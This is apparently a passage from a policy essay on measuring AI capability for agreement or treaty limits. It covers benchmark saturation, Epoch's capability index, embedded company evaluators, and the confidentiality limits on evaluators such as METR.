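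Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 86.4 percent, and GPT-4.1 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93 percent, and a limit of 95 percent would have restricted nobody. Understanding AI reports that companies have stopped publishing MMLU scores.

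Epoch AI's index avoids this by combining many tests. According to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it uses item response theory, which places model ability and benchmark difficulty on one scale. A model can then get a score from any subset of the benchmarks, and harder benchmarks can replace those that have become too easy.

Anthropic built its own index from Epoch AI's software. According to a companion page, *Epoch AI*, the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Kaplan's numbers showing the weakness of loss therefore come from a scale that outsiders can't reproduce either. This does not undermine his comparison, since the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large and both are OpenAI models, but it would matter a great deal if a treaty used the index as its limit.

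### Evaluators inside the companies

Kaplan's reply also discusses independent testers and embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed, and adds that scrutiny by regulators might deter companies from gaming the measure. Embedded evaluators could confirm which model is the newest, run a shared test on it and look for training changes that served only to worsen the score. They could also see how much computation went into reinforcement learning, which a loss score does not measure.

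They would be even more useful for Kaplan's last measure, how much AI speeds up AI research. No test set can measure this speedup, because it depends on how a company's staff work. The Rupture Brief reports Pachocki's view that models help researchers turn ideas into results but do not yet drive a research programme. Someone who sat with those researchers could check whether that was still true six months later. Lorica argues that the share of development work done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

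Evaluators with inside access may not be free to publish what they find. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), METR released a graph of index scores that included unreleased Anthropic models but could share almost none of the data behind it. dprkay tried to identify the models behind some of the points by matching their dates with those of public models. Readers of such a graph have to trust the evaluator, as the public had to trust the two governments when New START's fact sheets gave only six numbers.

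That may be enough for an agreement among American companies, which could all accept the same evaluator. Under a treaty, each government would need evaluators it trusted inside the other country's companies, and they would pose the same risk to secrets as resident inspectors.
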